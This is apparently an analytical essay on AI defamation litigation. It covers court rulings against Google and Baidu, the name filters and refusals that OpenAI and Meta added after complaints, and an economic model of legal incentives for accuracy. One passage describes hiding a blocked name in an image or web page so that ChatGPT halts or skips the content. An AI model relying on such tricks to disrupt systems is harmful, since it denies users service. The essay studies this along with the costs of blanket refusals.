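In a 36-page decision on 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She has not decided whether Google is liable.

On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Federal courts require the allegations to be plausible, while Delaware courts require only that they be conceivable, a standard they describe as closer to "possibility". Starbuck's figure of 2.8 million recipients, which he got from Google's AI, shows how low this standard is. The judge would not disregard the number yet, because the AI might conceivably track its users and have counted them correctly.

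Google also argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would have relied on the answers. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Adams left this question for later because the complaint did not include the disclaimers and she could not tell which warnings had appeared to which users. She distinguished the Walters ruling because the Georgia court had reached it after the parties exchanged evidence. She added that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to show that anyone believed the statement.

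The decision makes disclaimers less useful as a cheap way to end a case, but Google can raise them again with evidence. Walters's suit also got past this stage before it failed. The easiest response for Google and other developers is to keep better records of the warnings each user sees, which would help in court but have no effect on accuracy.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, treats it as a possible way to prove actual malice. If such chatbot statements can keep a lawsuit going, a developer has a reason to stop its chatbot from answering questions about its own design or what it has told other people. This might remove some falsehoods,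 because chatbots may well invent these answers, but only on a subject that interests plaintiffs. No later ruling in the case had emerged by mid-September 2026, when Calvert's article appeared.

### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that discussed other companies and did not mention the publisher.

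The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. The Munich Regional Court I heard the case in April and granted most of the injunction on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

German courts normally hold a search engine liable for what it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, which it treated as Google's own statements. The overview had put the material into its own words and structure. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The victims therefore could not have sued the owners of those pages, and protecting Google would have left the victims without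 an adequate remedy.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German press law already applies this principle to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It also remarked that the overview carried no sign that its content might be unreliable, so it is unclear whether a prominent warning would have helped Google.

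The plaintiffs did not have to prove fault to get the injunction, so the kind of evidence that helped OpenAI in Georgia, about training and industry leadership, would have been irrelevant. A rule like this depends on what the system said, so it is closer to a test of truthfulness than a rule about effort is. But it covers only statements that damage someone's legal interests.

Liability can also discourage accurate statements. Google had the burden of proving several of the damaging factual claims, such as that the publishers ignored written enquiries. It pointed to complaints in customer reviews, but the court found that reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts, and it treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case. A developer facing this burden has a reason to leave out criticism that it cannot prove, even if the criticism is correct.

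### Whether a patch would satisfy the Munich court

The order forbids only eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, as they appeared in the overviews. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google does not have to improve its statements about any other company, and it could probably comply by using a name filter to block overviews about these two.

The strongest reason to think that the court wanted more is its response to Google's claim that the problem had gone away. Google said that machine learning had revised the text, and the newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court still saw a risk that Google's algorithms would produce the old claims again. The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes in its *KI Flash* (2026) that switching off a specific answer is not sufficient.

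Google does not have to repair the whole system. The court considered the risk of repetition in deciding whether to grant an injunction, but that risk did not widen the list of forbidden claims. Google could have removed the risk by signing an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims about the same two companies. The court's concern about recurrence may even favour name filters over general accuracy work. Better training makes a particular falsehood less likely to return, but blocking every overview about a company comes much closer to ruling it out.

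The court's reasoning puts broader pressure on Google than its order does. The court found that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting their owners. A routine check would have caught the invented link between the publishers and the other companies. It would also catch an overview about a drug that went beyond its sources. But because Google had already received complaints, the court left open whether the duty to check begins only when someone complains. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. If the duty does begin only with a complaint, a developer could check only the answers about people who complain.

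Other German decisions also favour staying close to sources. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over AI texts that recommended cheaper imitations, noting that each statement linked to a matching search result. The legal question was different, but SKW Schwarz infers that a company is more likely to be liable the further its AI goes beyond the underlying pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

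Fidelity to sources would make many answers truer, though it does not help when the source is wrong. The Munich court relied partly on the overview's confident "Yes", its headings and its advice to customers. A developer could remove these features more easily than it could make its summaries faithful to their sources. The summaries would then look more like ordinary search results but contain the same factual errors.

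If Google appeals, as it has said it will, a higher court could still restore some of the protection that search engines enjoy.

### Section 230 and generated text

The Munich court's worry that victims would have nobody to sue also appears in the American debate over Section 230. Under this federal statute, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue Google for defamation over a page that its search engine merely links to. If the statute also covered chatbot answers, US defamation claims over most of them would have almost no chance of success, and developers would face almost no litigation risk from such claims.

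Volokh thinks Section 230 does not protect AI companies from liability for accusations their systems create. The statute protects a company only from liability for another party's information, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. When an AI system assembles an accusation that appears in none of its sources, the company that runs it has at least helped create the accusation. Volokh adds that immunity would leave the victim with no one to sue, whereas the victim of an ordinary online post can in principle sue its author.

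His argument is strongest when a system invents a claim entirely. It is weaker when the system accurately quotes a false newspaper report, because the information then more plausibly comes from someone else. If courts adopt this distinction, Section 230 will give American developers the same reason German developers have to keep their systems' output close to its sources.

### An apology from Baidu

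The Nanjing courts drew a distinction much like the one in Munich in the case of Li Xiaoliang, the lawyer whom Baidu's AI falsely described as a convicted criminal. They found no wrong in Baidu's "related searches" but held the company liable for the answer its AI composed. Baidu's arguments about hallucination and the limits of the technology failed. Mengchun Zhang, a Chinese lawyer whose summary appears in The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the judgment did not explain what standard of fault applies or what a platform must do to avoid liability.

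A developer reading the judgment would therefore learn that it can lose, but not how to avoid losing. It would also learn that the penalty can be small. Li won an apology but no damages, and Baidu did not apologize voluntarily after losing its appeal in March 2026. Bad publicity may have hurt Baidu more than the judgment did. With penalties this small, legal risk alone might not justify even an inexpensive patch, and it certainly would not justify general work on accuracy.

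The effects in the table's last column are inferences from what the courts wrote. Nobody has measured how any of these rulings changed a system's error rate.

| Ruling | Conduct that lowers the developer's risk | Expected effect on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, on meaning | Warning users repeatedly that answers may be wrong | None on the answers, though some users may check them |
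| Walters v. OpenAI, on negligence | Leading the industry in work against hallucination, and warning users | Positive across subjects, but the court credited effort and did not require a low error rate |
| Walters v. OpenAI, on actual malice | Having no knowledge of the particular falsehood | None, and little reason to look for errors about public figures |
| Starbuck v. Google (liability undecided) | Possibly keeping evidence of which warnings each user saw | None from better records |
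| Munich, the order | Never repeating the listed claims about two companies | Very small, since a name filter would probably comply |
| Munich, the reasoning | Checking overviews against their sources, or saying less about companies | Positive if developers check all overviews, small if they check only after complaints, and negative for users who lose accurate criticism |
| Nanjing ruling against Baidu | Unclear, because the court set no standard of care | Close to none, given the small penalty |

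## What developers do when a legal threat arrives

Developers usually respond to complaints about AI output long before a court rules. They have blocked the complainant's name, tried to correct the particular falsehood, withdrawn the product, settled, and in some cases apparently done nothing. Outsiders can often see how a product's behavior changed after a complaint, but companies seldom explain why, so most claims about motive are inferences from timing.

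### The Hood threat

Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, Australia, in November 2022. Members of the public then told him that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal from the early 2000s involving a subsidiary of the country's central bank. In April 2023 he said he might sue OpenAI unless it corrected the claim, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

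Within the 28 days Hood gave it, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). About a month after the threat, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT broke down whenever it reached Hood's name, and Ars Technica found the same thing in mid-2023.

Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Panichi (2024) reports in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* that OpenAI quietly settled, and that Hood's lawyer confirmed the company had agreed to remove the incorrect content. Hood, as noted earlier, said he dropped the case largely because of the cost. In The Courier, a local newspaper, he put that cost at tens of thousands of dollars. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI removed the statements and Hood then decided not to pay for a trial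 over damages. This is the best-documented link between a legal threat and a patch, but the confirmation comes from Hood's side, and OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names it blocks.

### How the name filter worked

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended any conversation. ChatGPT would start to answer, delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response". Within days, users and reporters found five other names with the same effect, including Hood's. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) likens this behavior to a single IF–THEN rule from an earlier era of computing.

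The error appeared even when the user's question did not contain the name. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered it. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre, quotes its co-founder Jonathan Zittrain as saying that the chatbot also failed on any question to which his name was the answer. The filter therefore checked ChatGPT's answers as well as its users' questions.

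The filter did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, or its test site for developers. This strongly suggests that OpenAI added a block to the consumer app without changing the model. A chatbot that another company built on the API could in principle still have repeated the bribery story, although Ars Technica does not report whether anyone checked.

Within the app, a filter like this nearly eliminates the chance of a new legal claim by the listed person. It blocks every statement about that person, true or false. Suppose users ask ChatGPT 1,000 questions about Hood in a year, and it would answer 900 of them correctly (both figures are invented). The filter would block 100 false answers and 900 true ones, and leave ChatGPT's errors on other subjects unchanged. In Hood's case, the true answer was to his credit, because he had exposed the bribery.

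The filter also causes problems for other people, because it matches a string of letters regardless of which David Mayer is meant. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil of that name. It also describes how Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could stop a chat by hiding the name in faint type inside an image of an equation. A website owner could similarly prevent ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

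The person who complained may not be satisfied either. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) quotes an email from Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, in which he objected to being "effectively erased" after he raised the error.

### Why those names

Only one of the six people on the list had clearly threatened to sue OpenAI, which is evidence against the explanation that OpenAI blocked people for making such threats.

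| Name | Known history with OpenAI | Status in early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened a defamation suit in 2023 | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Complained publicly in April 2023, but did not sue | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to have his data deleted | Blocked |
| Jonathan Zittrain, US law professor | Had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block | Blocked |
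| David Faber, probably the US news anchor | None known | Blocked |
| David Mayer, identity uncertain | None known | Unblocked; OpenAI then called the block a mistake |

Mark Walters is not on the list, although he had been suing OpenAI since mid-2023. Ars Technica tested his name and ChatGPT answered normally. A developer that was blocking everyone who sued would have blocked him. OpenAI may have thought that a block would look like an admission, or that it would win because his case was weak, but both explanations are guesses.

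Turley's case is consistent with a looser account, in which OpenAI blocked the names of people who might sue. He had written about the false accusation, and *The Washington Post* had covered it. But he told 404 Media that OpenAI never contacted him, so there is no documented connection between his complaint and the block.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response to a deletion request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. If so, OpenAI was still responding to legal risk, though not the risk of a defamation claim. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", and the company said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

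Nobody has established which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, if any. One candidate is a theatre historian in Manchester whose name a Chechen militant had used as an alias. He died in 2023, and defamation law does not protect the dead, so fear of libel would be an odd reason to block his name in 2024. Another is David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, who said he had made no request.

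404 Media also tested whether *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI could be the explanation, since it cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. The reporters tried several other writers cited in the suit, and ChatGPT discussed them all.

Techdirt accused Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, of falsely claiming to know why OpenAI blocked the names, and said his reporting contained the same speculation as everyone else's. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dates from the agreement with Hood and exists to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed this.

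OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, since the company says it does not comment on individual cases. Edwards has good reason to link the first filter to Hood. Techdirt is right about the other names, and Edwards himself wrote only that OpenAI "likely" added them after complaints about invented claims. Sandra Wachter was similarly careful, telling The New York Times that she "could assume" legal trouble was a consideration.

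The filters also have a technical explanation. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A language model does not store facts in a table that an engineer can edit, so blocking may have been the only fix OpenAI could make quickly.

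This matters for the stronger argument that developers choose patches because they cost less than general accuracy work. Techdirt makes roughly that claim, calling hard-coded blocks possibly "the least costly way" to avoid nuisance threats. But a company with no other quick remedy would have done the same. Techdirt also doubts that the method can last. Each new name blocks answers about everyone who shares it, so blocking thousands of names would make ChatGPT noticeably worse and give OpenAI more reason to look for a general fix.

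Whether the filters still operate in 2026 is unclear, because nobody appears to have published a test since April 2025. That month, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Turley was and got the usual error message. The group considered the block political censorship and pointed out that ChatGPT answered questions about one of Turley's opponents. But Hood and Zittrain were on the same list, and neither fits that explanation well.

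### Correcting one falsehood

In a targeted correction, developers try to stop the system from making a specific false claim while still letting it discuss the person. If the correction works, users lose nothing. It lowers the risk of a suit over that claim but only slightly reduces the total number of falsehoods.

Meta tried this with Robby Starbuck, according to his complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), which no court ever tested. On 5 August 2024 he learned that Meta AI, the company's chatbot, was telling people he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot, and his lawyer wrote to Meta the same day. On 23 August Meta's lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers to people asking about Starbuck, and that it considered the matter closed. On this account, the fix Meta's lawyer described applied only to answers about Starbuck.

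Starbuck alleges that the fix failed. In December 2024 Meta AI allegedly told one of his relatives that photos and videos showed him at the riot, and told a colleague that he had faced a misdemeanour charge. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, later apologised publicly and acknowledged that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Kaplan did not say why Meta had chosen that fix.

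A failed correction can leave a developer worse off than before. Starbuck's complaint relied heavily on Meta repeating the claims after he had reported them, which is the kind of evidence a public figure needs to prove actual malice. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make sure a fix works, and blocking the name altogether is more reliable than correcting the claim.

A broader improvement can also remove a dangerous falsehood. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered his children. By the time noyb complained on his behalf in March 2025, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT and the accusation had disappeared, according to an AFP report in Dawn (2025). noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system, though heise online describes this as a suspicion.

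Web search probably also makes ChatGPT more accurate about people who never complained and about subjects such as medicine, so developers don't remove legally dangerous errors only with patches. But OpenAI had added search before this complaint, and other developers added it for ordinary commercial reasons. The example shows that general improvements can lower legal risk, but not whether legal risk led to them.

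Search helps most when reliable pages about the person exist. Starbuck's complaint includes answers in which ChatGPT and xAI's Grok looked up court records and news reports, rejected the riot claim and traced it to Meta AI. By then he had publicised the error widely. A search tool would find much less about a private person with no press coverage.

### Refusing to discuss a person

By April 2025 Meta AI's website answered questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now". Like OpenAI's filter, this response blocked true statements about him as well as false ones. Starbuck argued that it added to the damage, because users would wonder what he had done to get banned.

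Meta's refusal was easier to get around than OpenAI's filter. Starbuck says he asked Meta AI who had persuaded IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply to change their diversity policies, and it named him, then repeated the claim about the riot in its next answer. The refusal apparently depended on his name appearing in the user's question, whereas ChatGPT's filter also caught names in its own answers.

The refusal also did not extend to Meta AI's voice feature. Starbuck alleges that, that same month, the voice feature told a colleague of his that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a crime over the riot and had promoted Holocaust denial. When he questioned it himself, he says, it suggested that the authorities consider taking away his children. If this is right, Meta had stopped the accusations in one channel while its model went on producing new and worse ones through another.

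A developer could refuse more broadly, for instance by declining every question about whether a named person has committed a crime. This would also protect people who never learn what a chatbot says about them, so it would reduce falsehoods much more than a list of blocked names drawn from complaints. But users would lose accurate answers about real convictions, which a landlord or an employer may have good reason to want, and the rule wouldn't reduce false statements about other subjects, such as drugs or treaties.

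### Withdrawing a product

At a US Senate hearing in October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google representative about Gemma, a family of AI models that anyone can download. She said Gemma had invented news articles linking her and Starbuck to child abuse allegations. She then found that it produced links to fake articles when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape.

Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday 31 October. Hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, calls Google vague about its reasons and infers from the timing that the removal was connected to the letter. Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI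 just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

Better evidence of the motive emerged three weeks later, though it was second-hand. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, reports that Google told her hallucinations were unavoidable and that taking Gemma off AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. If this account is accurate, Google presented the withdrawal as an answer to her complaint. That does not show that Google feared a lawsuit, because Blackburn had not sued and a senator can also hurt a company by questioning its staff in public.

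Withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio removed its errors there on every subject, medicine as well as senators. But users also lost its correct answers, and they could switch to another model with its own errors. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API or run copies they had already downloaded. Google could not recall the weights, and Blackburn complained that hundreds of other applications used them.

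She also reported that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent the allegations when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent such false allegations and had chosen not to with Gemma. One good answer from Gemini is weak evidence, since Gemini is a larger model and Google could have fixed that specific answer. Still, a plaintiff could use the comparison to argue that Google failed to take reasonable care. A developer that adds safeguards to its flagship product may therefore make its less protected products harder to defend in court.

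Blackburn demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. A shutdown would reduce both litigation risk and falsehoods to zero, but it would leave users with the silent system that Evans and colleagues warned about.

### Settling with the complainant

Starbuck sued Meta for more than $5 million in April 2025, and they settled that August. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta's Product Policy team on political bias and hallucinations, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. In a joint statement, he and Meta said that since engaging with him, the company had made "tremendous strides" in improving accuracy and reducing bias.

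This could be evidence against the whole argument. If a defamation suit led Meta to reduce hallucinations in general, the threat of litigation made its system more truthful even on subjects where nobody could sue. But the statement gives no error rates, and both parties had just settled and had reasons to describe the result favourably. It also says only that the improvement came after they began talking, and Meta had said in April that it was already updating its models as part of a continuous effort.

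The advisory role seems to concern politics more than accuracy. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* describes the job as advising Meta on how to prevent bias. A model can become more balanced on political questions without becoming more accurate about dates or drug interactions. Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity policies, so he had an obvious interest in this concession. A plaintiff who had lost customers would probably have asked for money.

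Settling gives a developer a known cost instead of an uncertain one and prevents a ruling that later plaintiffs could cite. Other people can still sue, and the settlement might encourage them. Starbuck sued Google two months after settling with Meta, although there is no evidence that the settlement prompted him.

### Leaving the output alone

Some developers appear not to respond. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, Starbuck alleges that he emailed Google's engineers and his lawyers corresponded with the company's, but Google "sat back and did nothing". He says one employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation. Google replied publicly that it discloses hallucinations and works hard to minimise them, and that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading,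 Bloomberg Law reports.

Keene and Grybniak also allege that false statements continued after they complained. These cases and the absence of a filter for Walters count against premise 1, that developers respond to litigation risk, at least if it means that they respond promptly to each complaint. A large company may receive too many complaints to act on each one, or may expect to win in court.

Neither court records nor the 2024 reports about ChatGPT can show how often developers respond to complaints with a patch. Court records probably exaggerate how often developers ignore complaints or fail to resolve them, because people whose complaints lead to a quick fix have less reason to sue. The ChatGPT reports have the opposite bias, because a filter that crashes a chat is easier to notice than a silent correction.

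| Response | Litigation risk | False statements | Cost to users | Evidence of a legal motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter (OpenAI) | Nearly gone for the listed person in the app | Fewer about that person only | No answers about that person or namesakes | Good for Hood, circumstantial or absent for the others |
| Targeted correction (Meta, 2024) | Lower if it works, higher if the claim returns | One claim fewer at best | Almost none | Good, since Meta's lawyer announced it to Starbuck's |
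| Refusal (Meta, 2025) | Lower, but only where it applies | Fewer about that person in text | No direct answers about that person | Strong inference from the dispute |
| Withdrawal (Google) | Lower on one site | Fewer on every subject there | Loss of the model on that site | Google's reply as Blackburn reports it, with political pressure as a rival explanation |
| Settlement (Meta) | One claim ends | Unknown | None known | Certain for the settlement, unknown for any accuracy work |
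| Web search (OpenAI) | Lower for people with good coverage online | Probably fewer on many subjects | Little | None known |
| No change (Google, allegedly) | Continues, and may grow after a complaint | Unchanged | None beyond the existing errors | Does not apply |

### What internal documents could show

In a US lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Starbuck's suit against Google is one place where such documents might emerge, but discovery had not begun when the judge let the case proceed in July 2026, as her remarks in Claims Journal indicate. Several kinds of record would bear on whether legal exposure sets a developer's priorities for accuracy:

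- The block list itself, with the date and reason for each name, and the requests that the company turned down. If people with lawyers got blocks and people with equally serious complaints but no lawyer did not, legal exposure would be the likely explanation.
- The queue of known errors, with the order in which engineers worked on them. The most useful comparison would be between a rare falsehood about someone who might sue and a common medical error that many users had reported.
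- Tests run after a complaint. If engineers checked only whether the system still made the claim about the complainant, they were aiming at the complaint. If they also measured errors about other people, they were aiming at something broader.
- Memos that weigh a block against retraining or better retrieval, especially any that give expected legal costs as the reason for the choice.
- Budgets and staffing before and after a threat.

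A block list driven by lawyers would not be enough to prove that lawyers had much influence on how truthful the system became, because one or two people could maintain the list while hundreds of others worked on general accuracy. The budgets would show whether legal work had taken staff or money away from fixing other errors. They might equally show that a lawsuit had persuaded executives to spend more on accuracy in general, which would support the case for relying on lawsuits.

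Plaintiffs may never see the most revealing records, because US law generally protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A memo about which falsehoods are likely to lead to a lawsuit could easily qualify. Engineers' tickets and test results are harder to withhold, so a researcher might have to infer the company's priorities from what the engineers fixed first.

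## A numerical model of a developer that minimises legal cost

The model below shows which errors a developer would fix first if it cared only about its own costs, using two kinds of error and two kinds of fix. It can show when legal pressure favours a patch over general accuracy work, but because its figures are invented, it can't show how often real developers face that choice.

The model adapts a standard one from the economics of accidents, set out in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005). An injurer spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. An AI developer pays for only part of the harm its system's falsehoods cause,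 and that part varies with the kind of falsehood.

### What the developer and society each minimise

For each kind of error i, let:

- nᵢ be the number of such errors the system makes in a year, after any fixes
- lᵢ be the average legal cost of one such error to the developer
- hᵢ be the average harm that one such error does to everyone it affects.

Let K be what the developer spends on fixes. The two sums are then:

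Developer: n₁l₁ + n₂l₂ + … + K

Society: n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + … + K

Without K, the developer's sum is the litigation risk R defined earlier, grouped by kind of error. Damages do not appear in society's sum because they only move money from the developer to the victim.

A fix that removes a share r of one kind of error saves the developer r × n × l and saves society r × n × h. If l/h equals 1 for every kind, the developer's incentives match society's interests. If l/h is 0.5 for every kind, the developer undervalues every fix by half and will skip some worthwhile ones, but it still ranks their benefits in the right order. When l/h differs between kinds, the developer can prefer a fix that does much less good.

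### A worked example

Suppose that a system makes two kinds of error in a year:

- Kind A: 10,000 damaging falsehoods about people, each with a legal cost of $500 and a harm of $1,000.
- Kind B: 100 million other falsehoods, each with no legal cost and a harm of $1.

Kind A therefore costs the developer $5 million and does $10 million of harm. Kind B costs the developer nothing and does $100 million of harm.

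A legal cost of $500 could come from a 1-in-400 chance of a $200,000 claim. Kind A would then produce 25 claims a year. Plaintiffs have filed few suits so far, so this probably exaggerates the legal pressure on a single developer.

The developer can spend $0.1 million on a filter that removes 90% of kind A errors, $10 million on general accuracy work that removes 30% of both kinds, or both. If it buys both, the general work removes 30% of the kind A errors that the filter missed.

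| Fix | Cost | Legal saving | Net gain to developer | Harm avoided | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $0.1m | $4.5m | +$4.4m | $9m | +$8.9m |
| General work | $10m | $1.5m | −$8.5m | $33m | +$23m |
| Both | $10.1m | $4.65m | −$5.45m | $39.3m | +$29.2m |

A developer that considers only legal cost buys the filter but doesn't do the general work. The filter cuts its litigation risk by 90% but reduces the number of falsehoods by only about 0.009%. Society also gains from the filter, but it would gain another $20.3 million if the developer did the general work as well.

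Buying the filter also weakens the legal incentive for general work. The amount such work would save in legal costs falls from $1.5 million to $0.15 million, because only $0.5 million of exposure remains.

The problem arises because the ratio of legal cost to harm differs between kinds of error, not simply because the developer pays too little. If errors of kind B also had a legal cost of half their harm, or $0.50 each, general work would save $16.5 million in legal costs on its own, or $15.15 million after the filter. The developer would then buy both fixes, even though it would still be paying for only half the harm.

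The example also depends on how much harm falsehoods of kind B do, which nobody has measured. The harm could range from none, for a wrong treaty date, to death, for wrong drug advice. Once the filter is in place, general work is worth its cost to society only if the average falsehood of kind B does more than about 32 cents of harm. If most of these errors are trivial, the developer may be right to use the filter and skip the general work.

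### When patches and accuracy work compete

So far, the filter does not reduce general accuracy. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding one task can make another suffer. Its example is paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

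In their model an agent, such as a teacher, divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. If risk plays no part, the best rate of reward for the measured task is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller. It can be negative, in which case the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more.

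For a developer, the measured task is avoiding legal claims, and the unmeasured one is avoiding falsehoods that don't lead to claims. The tasks compete if the same engineers do both. Suppose the developer already does the general work for commercial reasons, and a legal threat makes it move some of those engineers to the filter. Society loses overall if the general work then cuts errors by less than about 24%, instead of 30%. The filter costs only a hundredth as much as the general work, so a loss that large seems unlikely in this example. It becomes more plausible if complaints arrive constantly and senior engineers have to deal with each one.

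Work on one task can also improve accuracy on another. An engineer who builds a tool to check claims about people against court records may be able to reuse it for claims about drugs and medical records. Legal pressure would then improve accuracy on subjects where nobody can sue.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A developer would follow this advice by leaving the block list to a small legal team and accuracy to its researchers. The threat of lawsuits would then do little to reduce or increase the effort spent on accuracy.

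The analogy with employment is limited because courts award damages partly to compensate victims. An employer can weaken a reward that distorts the work, but someone who has lost customers because a model falsely accused them of a crime still needs compensation, even if the award distorts the developer's priorities.

### When the developer cannot predict who will sue

The filter in the example removes 90% of the dangerous errors, which requires the developer to know most of the dangerous names in advance. Real name filters covered a handful of people. If nobody can predict the next complainant, patches will miss most claims, and a developer may have to improve its system generally to reduce its legal risk. This is the main argument against the model's pessimistic result.

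*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives a technical reason why victims are hard to predict. A model can answer accurately about people who appear often in its training data, such as Richard Nixon, but may rely on a "best guess" about those who appear rarely. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 falsely claimed that Lemley, a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets, possibly because he had written academic articles on the subject. A developer that checked only its model's answers about likely plaintiffs would have missed that error. GPT-4 did not repeat the claim, so a general improvement may have removed a dangerous error that nobody had predicted. These examples date from 2023, and models that search the web may now guess less often about obscure people.

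To put this argument into the model, let L be the developer's total legal exposure and f the share of it that patches prevent. Patches leave (1 − f)L, and general work removes 30% of that. General work therefore pays for itself on legal grounds alone when:

0.3 × (1 − f) × L > $10 million

General work pays only if L exceeds about $333 million at f = 0.9, or about $35 million at f = 0.05. The example's exposure is $5 million, so general work would not pay there even if patches were completely useless. Unpredictable claims favour general work only if the developer's exposure is also large.

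The fourteen suits in the earlier table allow a rough estimate of f. In six, the plaintiff says the false statements continued after a complaint. If promptly blocking the name would have prevented those six suits and no others, f would be about 0.43. The true figure could be higher, because people whose complaints led to a quick fix had less reason to sue. It could be lower, because some of the six plaintiffs might have sued over the earlier statements anyway.

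A developer could predict the subjects of suits instead of the names involved. Refusing every question about crime, fraud or other trouble with the law might have prevented up to twelve of the fourteen suits, which would put f at up to 0.86.

| Kind of patch | Share of exposure prevented (f) | General work pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Names guessed in advance, mostly wrongly | 0.05 | $35m |
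| Block on a name soon after a complaint | 0.43 | $58m |
| Refusal of all questions about crime or fraud | 0.86 | $233m |
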